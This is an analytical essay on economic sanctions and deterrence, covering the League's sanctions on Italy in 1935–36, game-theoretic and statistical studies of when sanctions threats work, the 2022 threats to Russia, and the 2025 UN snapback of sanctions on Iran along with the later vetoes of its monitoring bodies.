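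Supporters of an oil embargo often cite a remark by Mussolini that is poor evidence of what an embargo would have done. According to the postwar memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia "within a week". He was talking to an ally about a danger he had escaped, and had reason to exaggerate it. Italy also had more than two months of oil in store, which makes a week implausible. The remark may still show that he had feared an embargo.

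### The Suez Canal

Britain and France could have hurt the Italian army more quickly by closing the Suez Canal. Italy had sent more than half a million soldiers to East Africa, and the short route for their supplies ran through the canal. A company based in Paris operated it, and British troops were stationed beside it. Closing it would have forced Italian ships to sail round Africa.

The Admiralty believed that closing the Suez Canal would by itself force Italy to give in, according to the historian Esmonde Robertson, whom Ristuccia quotes. Ristuccia thinks it was probably the only step short of fighting that could have changed the outcome in Ethiopia. Closing it might still have failed, because Italy had been shipping men and equipment since January 1935 and had built up large stores before it attacked.

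A treaty of 1888 required the Suez Canal to stay open to the ships of every country in war and peace, though some lawyers thought the Covenant overrode it. The main obstacle to closing the canal was the risk of war. Britain and France would have had to turn back Italian troopships, and Mussolini could hardly have abandoned an army overseas without a fight. Hoare and Laval agreed in September 1935, before the invasion, not to close the canal or blockade Italy. According to Robertson, both men admired Mussolini and feared that his fall would bring the Communists to power.

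Italian ships kept using the Suez Canal throughout the war. League members refused to sell Italy mules for the campaign, but Britain let Italian troopships pass through the canal within sight of a British garrison.

### The end of sanctions

Eden proposed an oil embargo to the Committee of Eighteen on 2 March 1936. The new French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, asked for another attempt at conciliation first. Five days later German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the peace treaty had barred them from entering. Italy was a guarantor of the Locarno agreement that Hitler had just broken, so France and Britain had a new reason not to quarrel with Italy. Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, left his capital on 2 May.

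The sanctions stayed in place for another two months. Some governments wanted to use them to make Italy give up what it had taken, and Italy's gold was still running down. But Mussolini would have had to surrender a completed conquest, and the members had shown that they would not fight or stop his oil. In June Neville Chamberlain, the British chancellor of the exchequer, called continuing the sanctions "the very midsummer of madness". His government soon supported lifting them.

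Haile Selassie came to Geneva and asked the Assembly on 30 June what answer he should take back to his people. The Assembly voted on 4 July to end the sanctions, and members lifted them on 15 July. Italy kept Ethiopia, moved closer to Germany and left the League in December 1937.

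## When the threat of sanctions deters

League members would have done far better with a threat that persuaded Mussolini to call off his invasion. Since the 1930s, political scientists have worked out what such a threat requires and collected records of well over a thousand disputes to see how often threats succeed.

### What the target weighs

The senders are the states that impose sanctions, and the target is the state they aim at. A threat of sanctions deters the target from a breach when

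d × a × C > G

Here d is the probability that others detect the breach, and a is the probability that the coalition then acts. C is what the target would lose under sanctions, and G is what it would gain from the breach. All four are the target's estimates, made before it decides. Putting C and G in the same units is a large simplification, because a dictator may be comparing lost trade with national glory.

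Suppose that d is 0.9, C is 10 and G is 4. If the target thinks the coalition has a 30 percent chance of acting, it expects sanctions to cost it 2.7, which is less than its gain, so it goes ahead. At 60 percent, the expected cost is 5.4 and the threat deters it. The threshold is about 44 percent, so a target that puts the chance at 40 percent goes ahead even though sanctions, if imposed, would cost it two and a half times its gain.

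Delay and leakage both reduce C. Suppose the target's stocks protect it for three months, after which it loses 1 unit a month. If the senders keep the sanctions up for thirteen months, the target loses 10 units in total. If an outside supplier replaces 30 percent of that loss, the total falls to 7. If instead the target finishes its conquest in the seventh month and the senders lift the sanctions two months later, the sanctions will have had an effect for only six months.

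| Sanctions | C | Expected cost if a = 0.6 | Chance of action needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen months, no leakage | 10 | 5.4 | 44% |
| Thirteen months, 30 percent leakage | 7 | 3.8 | 63% |
| Nine months, no leakage | 6 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Nine months, 30 percent leakage | 4.2 | 2.3 | Even certain action would fail |

Delay does the most harm when nobody can reverse the gain. If sanctions can make the target hand back what it took, the senders have a reason to continue until it does. The target then risks losing G as well as incurring C, so the condition becomes d × a × (C + G) > G, and in the first row of the table a 32 percent chance of action would be enough. But once a state has tested a nuclear weapon, sanctions cannot remove its knowledge of how to build one. The senders keep losing trade with little prospect of a result, and a target that expects them to give up will count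 only its losses up to that point. Italy, for instance, finished its conquest before the boycott could exhaust its foreign currency.

### Whether the senders would act

The senders decide whether to act after the breach, when their threat has already failed and carrying it out will cost them trade. They will act only if they prefer that to backing down:

s × V + R > K

In this condition, s is the probability that sanctions will make the target comply, V is what compliance is worth to the senders, and K is what they lose by imposing sanctions. R is what they gain from having their next threat believed. If V is 6, s is 0.3 and K is 3, the senders expect to gain 1.8 from compliance and lose 3. They will back down unless R is more than 1.2.

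A credible threat is one the target believes because the sender would choose to carry it out when the time came. To judge this, the target reasons backwards from the last decision, asking what each side would choose at each point. If it finds that the sender would not impose the sanctions, it will ignore the threat, however severe they would be. Senders can make their threats more credible by sharing the losses from sanctions, so that the worst-affected members lose less, or by passing laws that impose the sanctions unless someone stops them.

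*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets out a fuller version of this reasoning, which Morgan developed with Anne Miers in 1999. After the sender threatens sanctions, the target gives way or holds out. If it holds out, the sender imposes sanctions or backs down. If the sender imposes them, the target complies or stands firm. A sender that prefers backing down to either result of sanctions will never impose them, and a target that knows this will never give way.

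The more interesting case is a sender that would impose sanctions if it expected them to work, but does not know what kind of target it faces. A weak target would comply once sanctions began, whereas a tough one would stand firm. Weak targets therefore have a reason to bluff, and the sender has to impose sanctions sometimes to discourage them. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the probabilities are:

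chance that a weak target holds out = (1 − p) × K / (p × (V − k))

chance that the sender then imposes sanctions = G / (G + c)

Here p is the share of weak targets, K is the sender's cost from lasting sanctions, and k is its smaller cost if the target soon complies. For a weak target, G is the gain from getting its way and c is the cost of brief sanctions.

Suppose 60 of 100 targets are weak, V is 10, K is 4, k is 2, and G and c are both 4. A third of the weak targets hold out, as do all 40 tough ones, and the sender sanctions half of those that hold out.

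| Outcome | Disputes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The target gives way to the threat | 40 |
| The target holds out and the sender backs down | 30 |
| The target complies after sanctions begin | 10 |
| The target stands firm under sanctions | 20 |

The sender got its way in 50 of 100 disputes, and in 40 of those it imposed nothing. An observer who studied only the 30 disputes in which it imposed sanctions would find that they worked in 10. This is a selection effect, because threats that work never become sanctions, so sanctions fall mostly on targets that were always going to resist. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concludes from models of this kind that most successful coercion should end with sanctions threatened but not imposed.

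The arithmetic shows how large a selection effect could be, but real governments may not behave this way. The model predicts, for example, that threats will succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the sender little and when the issue matters a lot to it. Morgan and Kobayashi tested several such predictions against records of actual disputes and found no support for them. They think senders and targets seem to take very little notice of each other, at least in the ways the theory expects. They suggest studying how sanctions are legally enforced and how individual firms adjust to them. This is strong evidence against the model, which Morgan helped to create, though threats could still work for simpler reasons.

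### How often sanctions succeed

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the first large statistical study of sanctions in 1985. Their second edition, in 1990, covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or 34 percent. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sender achieved its aim and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and called it a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. Sanctions meant to disrupt a minor military adventure succeeded a third of the time, and those seeking other major changes, such as the surrender of territory, succeeded a quarter of the time.

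Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. A case counted as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible. Of the other 35 cases, Pape concluded that force had settled 18, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and considered the evidence in three too unclear to decide. White rule in Rhodesia, for instance, ended in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions, but Pape credits the guerrillas, who grew much stronger from the mid-1970s.

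The cases Pape reclassified include both of the League's successful threats. He thinks Yugoslavia withdrew in 1921 because of a military threat from Italy, and Greece in 1925 because of a League naval threat. The reported plans for a blockade partly support the Greek reclassification, but the Yugoslav one is harder to accept because lenders reacted so quickly to the threat of sanctions.

Pape was right that the original study counted several military victories as successes for sanctions, including Britain's recapture of the Falkland Islands in 1982. But his recount could only lower the number of successes, since it did not look for any among the 75 cases the study had counted as failures. It also gives sanctions little credit when a target faces economic and military pressure together. For example, Pape attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat,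 although Britain also faced a run on the pound that the United States refused to help stop.

Elliott defended the study, and the exchange continued with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. By its third edition, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) had grown to 174 case studies. According to figures from that edition and later updates, printed in Cato Unbound, sanctions seeking modest policy changes succeeded in 7 of 11 cases before 1970 and in 16 of 35 between 1970 and 2014.

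Neither side of this argument had a good record of threats that senders never carried out. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) tried to compile one in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. Their dataset, TIES, contains 1,412 disputes. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 and only threatened them in the other 567. The researchers searched newspapers and news archives for possible cases, then wrote a summary of each for coders to classify.

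The success rate in TIES depends heavily on how success is defined. If success requires the target to give way at least partly, the rate is 27 percent of all cases. It rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases without a known outcome are left out. The second definition is generous, because a settlement usually means that the sender made concessions too. Nearly half the cases were trade disputes, which Pape would exclude.

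Using the broader definition, Morgan and colleagues found 576 successes, 262 of which came before the sender had imposed anything. People who study only imposed sanctions therefore miss a large share of the successes. Dividing 262 by the 567 threat-only cases gives 46 percent, which overstates how often threats work because the other 845 cases include threats that failed and were followed by sanctions.

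Even TIES leaves out much of what deterrence might achieve. American law threatens sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or explodes a nuclear device, but the dataset records a case only when a particular country breaks the rule or is explicitly threatened. Morgan and colleagues had good reason to do this, since it would be absurd to count every country that complied as a success. But some of those countries may have complied because of the threat, and we can't tell how many from a list of disputes.

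Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of TIES to test which of 18 factors make success more likely. Previous studies had contradicted one another, partly because each tested a few factors in one statistical model. Bapat and colleagues instead ran a regression for every possible combination of factors, 262,143 in all, first for threats and imposed sanctions together and then for each separately. Two factors, high costs for the target and the involvement of an international institution, were reliably linked to success in all three sets of regressions. Costs to the sender had no consistent effect.

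The first result fits the deterrence condition, because higher costs mean a larger C. An institution may help by persuading the target that the senders will act, though governments may also use institutions for disputes they already expect to win. The target's trade with the sender was linked to success after sanctions began but not at the threat stage, and Bapat and colleagues do not explain the difference.

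The Global Sanctions Data Base, the largest current collection of sanctions cases, cannot be used to estimate how often threats deter, because it covers only sanctions that were imposed. Release 5 contains 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025, according to the database's *Publications* page. The database grades the outcome of each political objective, but it does not record threats, as Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) explain of the previous release in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*.

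### Nuclear programmes that never began

The best evidence that sanctions can deter comes from nuclear proliferation. Since 1976 the United States has made aid to many countries conditional on their not seeking nuclear weapons. Congress wrote the penalties into law, so a president who wanted to overlook a violation had to find a legal way round them. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller.

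Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of sanctions helped cause this decline. Countries with much to lose from American sanctions mostly decided not to start nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, so the policy looks like a failure if only those cases are counted. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) compared countries by how much they depended on the United States, and found that dependent ones had been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the policy began.

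We would expect this from the selection effect. A government that starts a weapons programme despite a well-known threat of sanctions has usually decided that it can bear them or that they will not come. Miller found one kind of exception, using Pakistan and Taiwan as case studies. A credible threat could stop an existing programme if the country depended on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Both conditions held in Taiwan, which abandoned its efforts under American pressure.

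Pakistan's case shows how a sanctioning country's other interests can undermine its threat, even when the penalty is automatic, if its legislature can waive the penalty. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's uranium enrichment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. Congress allowed aid to resume in 1981, and Pakistan continued its nuclear work.

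Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they may have less need for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, probably also discouraged some governments from seeking them. These influences are hard to separate from fear of sanctions, but the timing of the decline and the documents from individual cases give Miller's argument more support than a correlation alone would. ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which reviewers largely accepted the argument.

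Deterring a nuclear weapons programme was also easier than deterring an army about to invade. Such a programme usually takes years, so others have time to detect it and sanctions have time to hurt before the gain becomes irreversible.

### Whether larger coalitions do better

An outside supplier weakens sanctions, so sanctions should work better when more states impose them. Lisa Martin began her 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation* from this assumption, writing that without cooperation from other states, a sanctioning state's efforts "probably will be futile". She also found that this cooperation was hard to obtain.

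The early data did not support the assumption that sanctions work better when more states cooperate. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, reported that repeated tests had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Yet the coalitions had more economic weight than single states. In the ten cases with the most cooperation, the senders together accounted for 56 percent of the target's trade, compared with 18 percent when a state acted alone. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1999), in *Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions*, describe the same puzzle: joint sanctions can do more economic damage yet often achieve less politically.

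One possible explanation is that senders seek partners mainly for their hardest disputes, where the target is least likely to give way. Another is that a coalition cannot easily accept a compromise, because its members have already bargained over their demands. Drezner tested both against a third, that coalitions fall apart. Governments join, their own exporters then press them to cheat or leave, and a target that expects this waits for it to happen. The evidence favoured the third explanation. Coalitions without an international organisation did significantly worse than a single sender, while those with one did better. Drezner thinks such organisations help mainly by reassuring each member that the others will stay, and by giving governments an answer to domestic critics.

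Miers and Morgan gave a different reason in a 2002 article. If the sanctioning states want only one thing, such as a troop withdrawal, they may disagree about how much to accept, but their positions lie along a line and they can settle near the middle. If they also want elections and the release of prisoners, there may be no such middle. For almost any joint demand, some majority would prefer a different mixture, and the target can split the coalition by offering a concession that satisfies only part of it. An institution with fixed procedures can prevent this by settling what the members are demanding.

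TIES then reversed the basic finding. Among cases with a known outcome, Morgan and colleagues report that the target gave way at least partly in 51 percent of multilateral efforts and 31 percent of unilateral ones. Bapat and Morgan (2009), in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, had found the same multilateral advantage in the earlier version of the data, as well as support for the argument about issues and institutions. But when Bapat and colleagues tested all 18 factors in 2013, the number of senders had no reliable effect of its own, while an institution's involvement did.

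The raw advantage of coalitions in TIES may therefore come largely from the institutions that often organise them. This would also fit Drezner's results, although he used a different set of cases. A larger coalition raises C by closing off alternative suppliers, but it can lower a. Suppose sanctions need every member's consent, and each member independently has a 90 percent chance of giving it. The chance that all members consent is 59 percent with five members but only 35 percent with ten. If the extra five raise C from 10 to 12 and d stays at 0.9, the expected cost to the target still falls from 5.3 to 3.8, so the threat would no longer deter a target that stands to gain 4.

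Real governments do not decide independently, because each watches what the others do. The calculation also changes if willing members can impose sanctions without the rest, as about fifty did against Italy in 1935. New members then add to the pressure but cannot block it, though the target can still hope that an important member will refuse to take part.

### The threats to Russia before February 2022

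When Russia massed troops around Ukraine in late 2021, the United States and its allies warned that an invasion would bring severe sanctions. President Joe Biden gave President Vladimir Putin that warning in a video call on 7 December. Five days later, the G7 foreign ministers promised "massive consequences and severe cost". Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and the allies carried out their threat within days.

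American officials published intelligence about the build-up for months, and commercial satellites photographed it, so detection was not the problem. Putin had more reason to doubt that the coalition would hold together. The European Union bought around 40 percent of its imported gas from Russia, and the sanctions that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had been mild. In January Biden remarked that a "minor incursion" might leave the allies arguing about what to do. In February, at a joint press conference with Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, Biden said an invasion would end Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, but Scholz would not name the pipeline.

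The threat was also vague about the most severe sanction. Russia had built up about $630 billion in foreign reserves, partly as protection against sanctions, and the allies froze nearly half within days of the invasion. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said afterwards that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined the freeze. If he was telling the truth, it did nothing to deter the invasion, because a target can weigh only the losses it foresees. But if the allies had announced the freeze in December, Russia could have moved some of the money out of reach. League members had faced the same difficulty over oil in 1935.

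Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked for some sanctions before Russia attacked. American officials refused because imposing them early would have given Russia less reason to hold back. Their reasoning was sound but incomplete. A country can no longer threaten sanctions it has already imposed, but imposing a few early might have made the threat of the rest more believable. It might also have exposed the allies' disagreements.

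Russia could reasonably have expected to keep trading with much of the world. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced its trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent relative to its trade with other countries. They compared Russia's trade with that of many other pairs of countries, using a standard model in which trade depends on the size of each economy and the barriers between them. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than diversion alone would explain, so the barriers to it must have fallen. Yalcin and colleagues think this growth could have offset Russia's losses, or even left it better off, but they advise caution because their estimates are relative and wartime trade data are less reliable.

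Putin may also have wanted Ukraine so badly that no plausible sanctions would have stopped him. He seems to have expected a quick victory, after which the allies would have had to decide whether to keep paying for sanctions over something they could not undo. Either a high G or a low estimate of a would have led to the invasion, so we cannot tell from one failure which mattered more. Miller's findings about nuclear weapons show that Biden went too far when he said in March 2022 that "sanctions never deter".

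### Fear of blockade and the search for self-sufficiency

A threat can also change what a state does long before it considers a breach. Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* that the prospect of sanctions helped drive Italy, Germany and Japan towards self-sufficiency and then towards conquest. All three had seen what the blockade of 1914–1918 did to Germany, and the sanctions on Italy showed that the League might try something similar in peacetime.

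The sequence of events gives this some support. In March 1936, while the sanctions were in force, Mussolini announced a programme to make Italy as self-sufficient as possible. That August Hitler wrote a memorandum demanding that the German economy be ready for war within four years, and his government spent heavily on synthetic fuel and rubber. According to the memoirs of Carl Burckhardt, the League's commissioner in Danzig, Hitler told him in August 1939 that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany out again. Some historians doubt Burckhardt's account.

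Japan is the clearest example of sanctions hastening an attack. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japan's assets, and the freeze soon cut off that supply. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies before its reserves ran out.

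In the deterrence condition, a state that makes synthetic fuel lowers C for every future threat. Conquering an oilfield also lowers C, but the state gains the oil too, so fear of sanctions can raise G. A strong and credible threat might still deter the state. But a threat that frightens a government without convincing it that others will act in time may make aggression more likely, because it gives the government both a reason and an opportunity to prepare.

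Other historians' work suggests that Mulder's argument explains only part of what happened. In the 1920s, before the League had imposed sanctions on anyone, Hitler had already written about conquering land in the east. Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), emphasizes Hitler's wish for a territory with resources to match those of the United States. Germany also began to restrict imports tightly in 1934 because it was running out of foreign currency.

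Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the Japanese army's pursuit of self-sufficiency to officers who had studied Germany's defeat in 1918. This supports Mulder's account of the fear of blockade, but it weakens the case against the League, because those officers would have drawn the same lesson if Article 16 had never existed. The Kwantung Army seized Manchuria four years before League members imposed sanctions on Italy, and Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China for four years when the United States cut off its oil.

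Fear of being cut off probably affected the timing and direction of these conquests more than the decision to expand. Even so, that fear led the League's most likely targets to spend the late 1930s making themselves harder to sanction, after the League had shown that it would not use its strongest measures.

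## How the United Nations and the Iran nuclear deal changed the decision rule

Under the League, each government decided for itself whether a state had broken the Covenant and what to do about it. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave both decisions to a Security Council and gave five great powers a veto over them. Seventy years later, diplomats negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme devised a way to restore UN sanctions without the risk of a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which still deny that the sanctions are in force.

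### What the drafters changed in 1945

Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order members to cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations with the offender, wholly or in part. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, so a government that doubts a finding must still act on it. UN members gave up the freedom that Switzerland had claimed in 1935.

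The Council can also impose sanctions before a war begins, which the League could not do. A threat to the peace is enough, and the Council has treated the spread of nuclear weapons as such a threat.

The drafters were less successful in providing for military force. The Charter allows the Security Council to use force, including a blockade, if economic measures have failed or seem likely to fail. Members promised to make troops available under special agreements with the Council, but they never concluded any. The Council can therefore authorise willing states to fight but cannot make others join them, so in this respect it is little better off than the League's Council was.

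Decisions of the UN Security Council need nine votes from its fifteen members, so no elected member can block a decision alone. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a decision by voting against it, though not by abstaining. When the Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute, the parties to the dispute must abstain. The drafters of the UN Charter did not apply this rule to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself or any state it wants to protect.

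League members bypassed Italy's vote in 1935, but UN members cannot bypass a permanent member's veto in the Security Council. Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. The allied sanctions that followed bound only the governments that chose to impose them.

The UN's drafters accepted the veto because they wanted the great powers to join. The absence of the United States had weakened the League, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have joined an organisation that could order sanctions against it. The drafters could also argue that trying to coerce a great power might start the kind of war the UN was meant to prevent. The UN system was therefore stricter than the League's for most countries, but it could not be enforced against the five countries most likely to cause a world war.

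### From the inspectors to the Council

A nuclear breach reaches the UN Security Council in stages. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors visit declared sites, measure the material and compare it with the state's records. The agency's Director General reports their findings to a Board of Governors from 35 countries. The Board decides by majority vote, without vetoes, whether the state has failed to comply and whether to report it to the Council, the only body that can order sanctions.

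Iran went through all these stages in the 2000s. An Iranian opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in August 2002, and the Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council first told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. The first sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation. Russia and China voted for them, and if either had used its veto, the inspectors' work would have led to no penalty.

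### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. The American ambassador said the deal would cut Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by two-thirds and its enriched uranium by 98 percent. In return, the Council would lift the sanctions and other restrictions in six resolutions it had passed between 2006 and 2010. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, whose text appears with the ambassador's remarks in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

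Western governments worried about what would happen if Iran cheated. Once the Council had lifted the sanctions, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore agreed on a snapback, under which sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. Resolution 2231 set out the procedure:

1. Any state taking part in the deal may notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". It does not need a finding from the IAEA or the support of another government.
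2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council adopts the resolution, the sanctions stay lifted. This takes nine votes and no veto.
4. If it does not, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

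The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the problem has been solved.

A veto can only stop the Council from adopting a resolution, so it protects the target when the Council votes on imposing sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, the Council would instead vote on continuing Iran's sanctions relief, and a veto would bring the sanctions back. Russia could vote for relief, but it could not make eight other members do the same or stop Britain from vetoing it. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 had reversed the vote in a similar way, but it judged a state by its conduct, whereas under Resolution 2231 one participant's belief that there had been significant non-performance was enough to start the process.

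Snapback also had an expiry date. If nobody used it by 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, the resolution would lapse and the old sanctions could return only through an ordinary vote. The European governments therefore had to start the 30-day process by mid-September 2025, whether or not the timing suited diplomacy.

Even an automatic procedure depends on other states agreeing that whoever started it was entitled to. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected this argument, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that UN sanctions were back, but hardly any other government applied them.

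### The sanctions return

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards obligations. The years-old dispute concerned uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

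Britain, France and Germany (the E3) offered to extend the October deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 28 August they stopped waiting for Iran to do so and submitted their notification. In it, the E3 (2025) wrote that each was "acting individually in our national capacity", so the complaint would stand even if one of them withdrew.

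Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September about resuming inspections. The pressure may well have helped bring this about, but France wanted firmer steps, including information on where some 450 kilograms of enriched uranium was.

On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Council to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution fell five votes short, so no Western government had to use its veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months and lost by the same margin. The six resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, as the E3 confirmed in a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office.

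Russia rejected this. Its representative said that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the Europeans had bypassed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. China's state broadcaster CGTN (2025) added that this procedure allowed 35 days, and that snapback could follow only if the procedure failed.

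Britain replied that Resolution 2231 required only a notification. The text supports this, since it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures first. China also objected that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal and depriving Iran of its economic benefits, which is a stronger argument as a matter of fairness. France answered that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal since 2019. Both accounts are largely true, but under the resolution a state's right to complain did not depend on whether other participants had kept their promises.

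### Sanctions without monitors

Since 18 October 2025 the Council's members have disagreed about what the law is. Russia says that Resolution 2231 expired that day and that its expiry took the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The UK government maintains in *A negotiated settlement is the only long-term solution* (2026) that every state must carry out all six resolutions.

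Snapback was also supposed to revive a committee of Council members to oversee the sanctions, called the 1737 Committee after one of the resolutions, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. But the reversed vote applied only to the sanctions. Russia and China could obstruct the ordinary decisions needed to staff and renew these bodies.

They began with the committee's chair. Council members allocate all their committee chairs together, and Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) found that the dispute over Iran had prevented agreement on any of them for the year. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that by August the deadlock had lasted eight months and delayed unrelated work, while each month's Council president acted as caretaker.

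The United States held the presidency in March 2026 and put the committee on the agenda. Russia and China objected but lost by 11 votes to 2 because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes (The Express Tribune, 2026). They had more success against the panel of experts, whose members were proposed by the UN Secretary-General but never approved. When the United States tried to extend the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, the vote was again 11 to 2, but this time the two opposing votes were vetoes (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026).

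| Step | What it takes | Could Russia or China stop it alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board reports Iran | A majority of those voting | No | Passed 23–3, September 2026 |
| Old sanctions return | One complaint, unless the Council votes for relief | No | Returned, September 2025 |
| Council discusses the committee | Nine votes | No | Passed 11–2, March 2026 |
| Council shares out committee chairs | General agreement | Yes | Still deadlocked in August 2026 |
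| Council extends the expert panel | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Vetoed, September 2026 |
| Council imposes new sanctions | Nine votes and no veto | Yes | Unlikely |

Russia had ended a similar panel before. From 2009 a UN panel of experts reported on how states were carrying out the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme. The sanctions had no end date, but the Security Council had to renew the panel every year. In March 2024 thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, and the panel closed at the end of April.

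Russia had wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions too, but it also had a motive for getting rid of the panel of investigators. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) points out that the panel's last report documented several Russian violations of the sanctions. Russia was by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine.

The United States and ten other countries set up their own team to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. France has said it will study how to enforce the sanctions on Iran, and the Associated Press mentions a similar team as one possibility. Such a team can publish evidence without Russia's permission, but it lacks the UN panel's official standing, and states that dislike its findings can more easily dismiss them as Western propaganda.

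Russia and China deny that the sanctions on Iran exist, but the sanctions on North Korea were undisputed law when their monitoring ended. Russia and China could not repeal either set of sanctions because the Western powers would have vetoed it, so they targeted the people who would report violations. A compute agreement with automatic penalties would have the same weakness if keeping its inspectors required an annual vote.

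### What the automatic trigger achieved

Snapback did change how some governments acted. The European Union reinstated its own sanctions within days, and Turkey, Iran's neighbour, froze the assets of people and organisations on the UN's lists. These governments now had a legal duty to act, whereas a coalition could only have asked them to. The duty should also last, since Russia and China cannot lift the UN sanctions without the consent of the United States, Britain and France.

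The restored UN sanctions probably had a modest economic effect, even leaving aside the states that ignored them. The resolutions freeze assets, ban arms deals and restrict Iran's missile programme, but they do not ban the sale of Iran's oil, most of which goes to China. The League's list of banned exports in 1935 also left out the trade that mattered most. An American representative called the UN resolutions "narrowly scoped" in September 2025. The United States tries to stop the oil trade through its own sanctions, which never depended on the Council.

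Even the arms ban may not have stopped Russia from trading weapons with Iran. In a US government editorial published by VOA, an American ambassador accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 and of repeatedly buying Iranian missiles. The United States was at odds with both countries, and there was no UN panel to check the claim.

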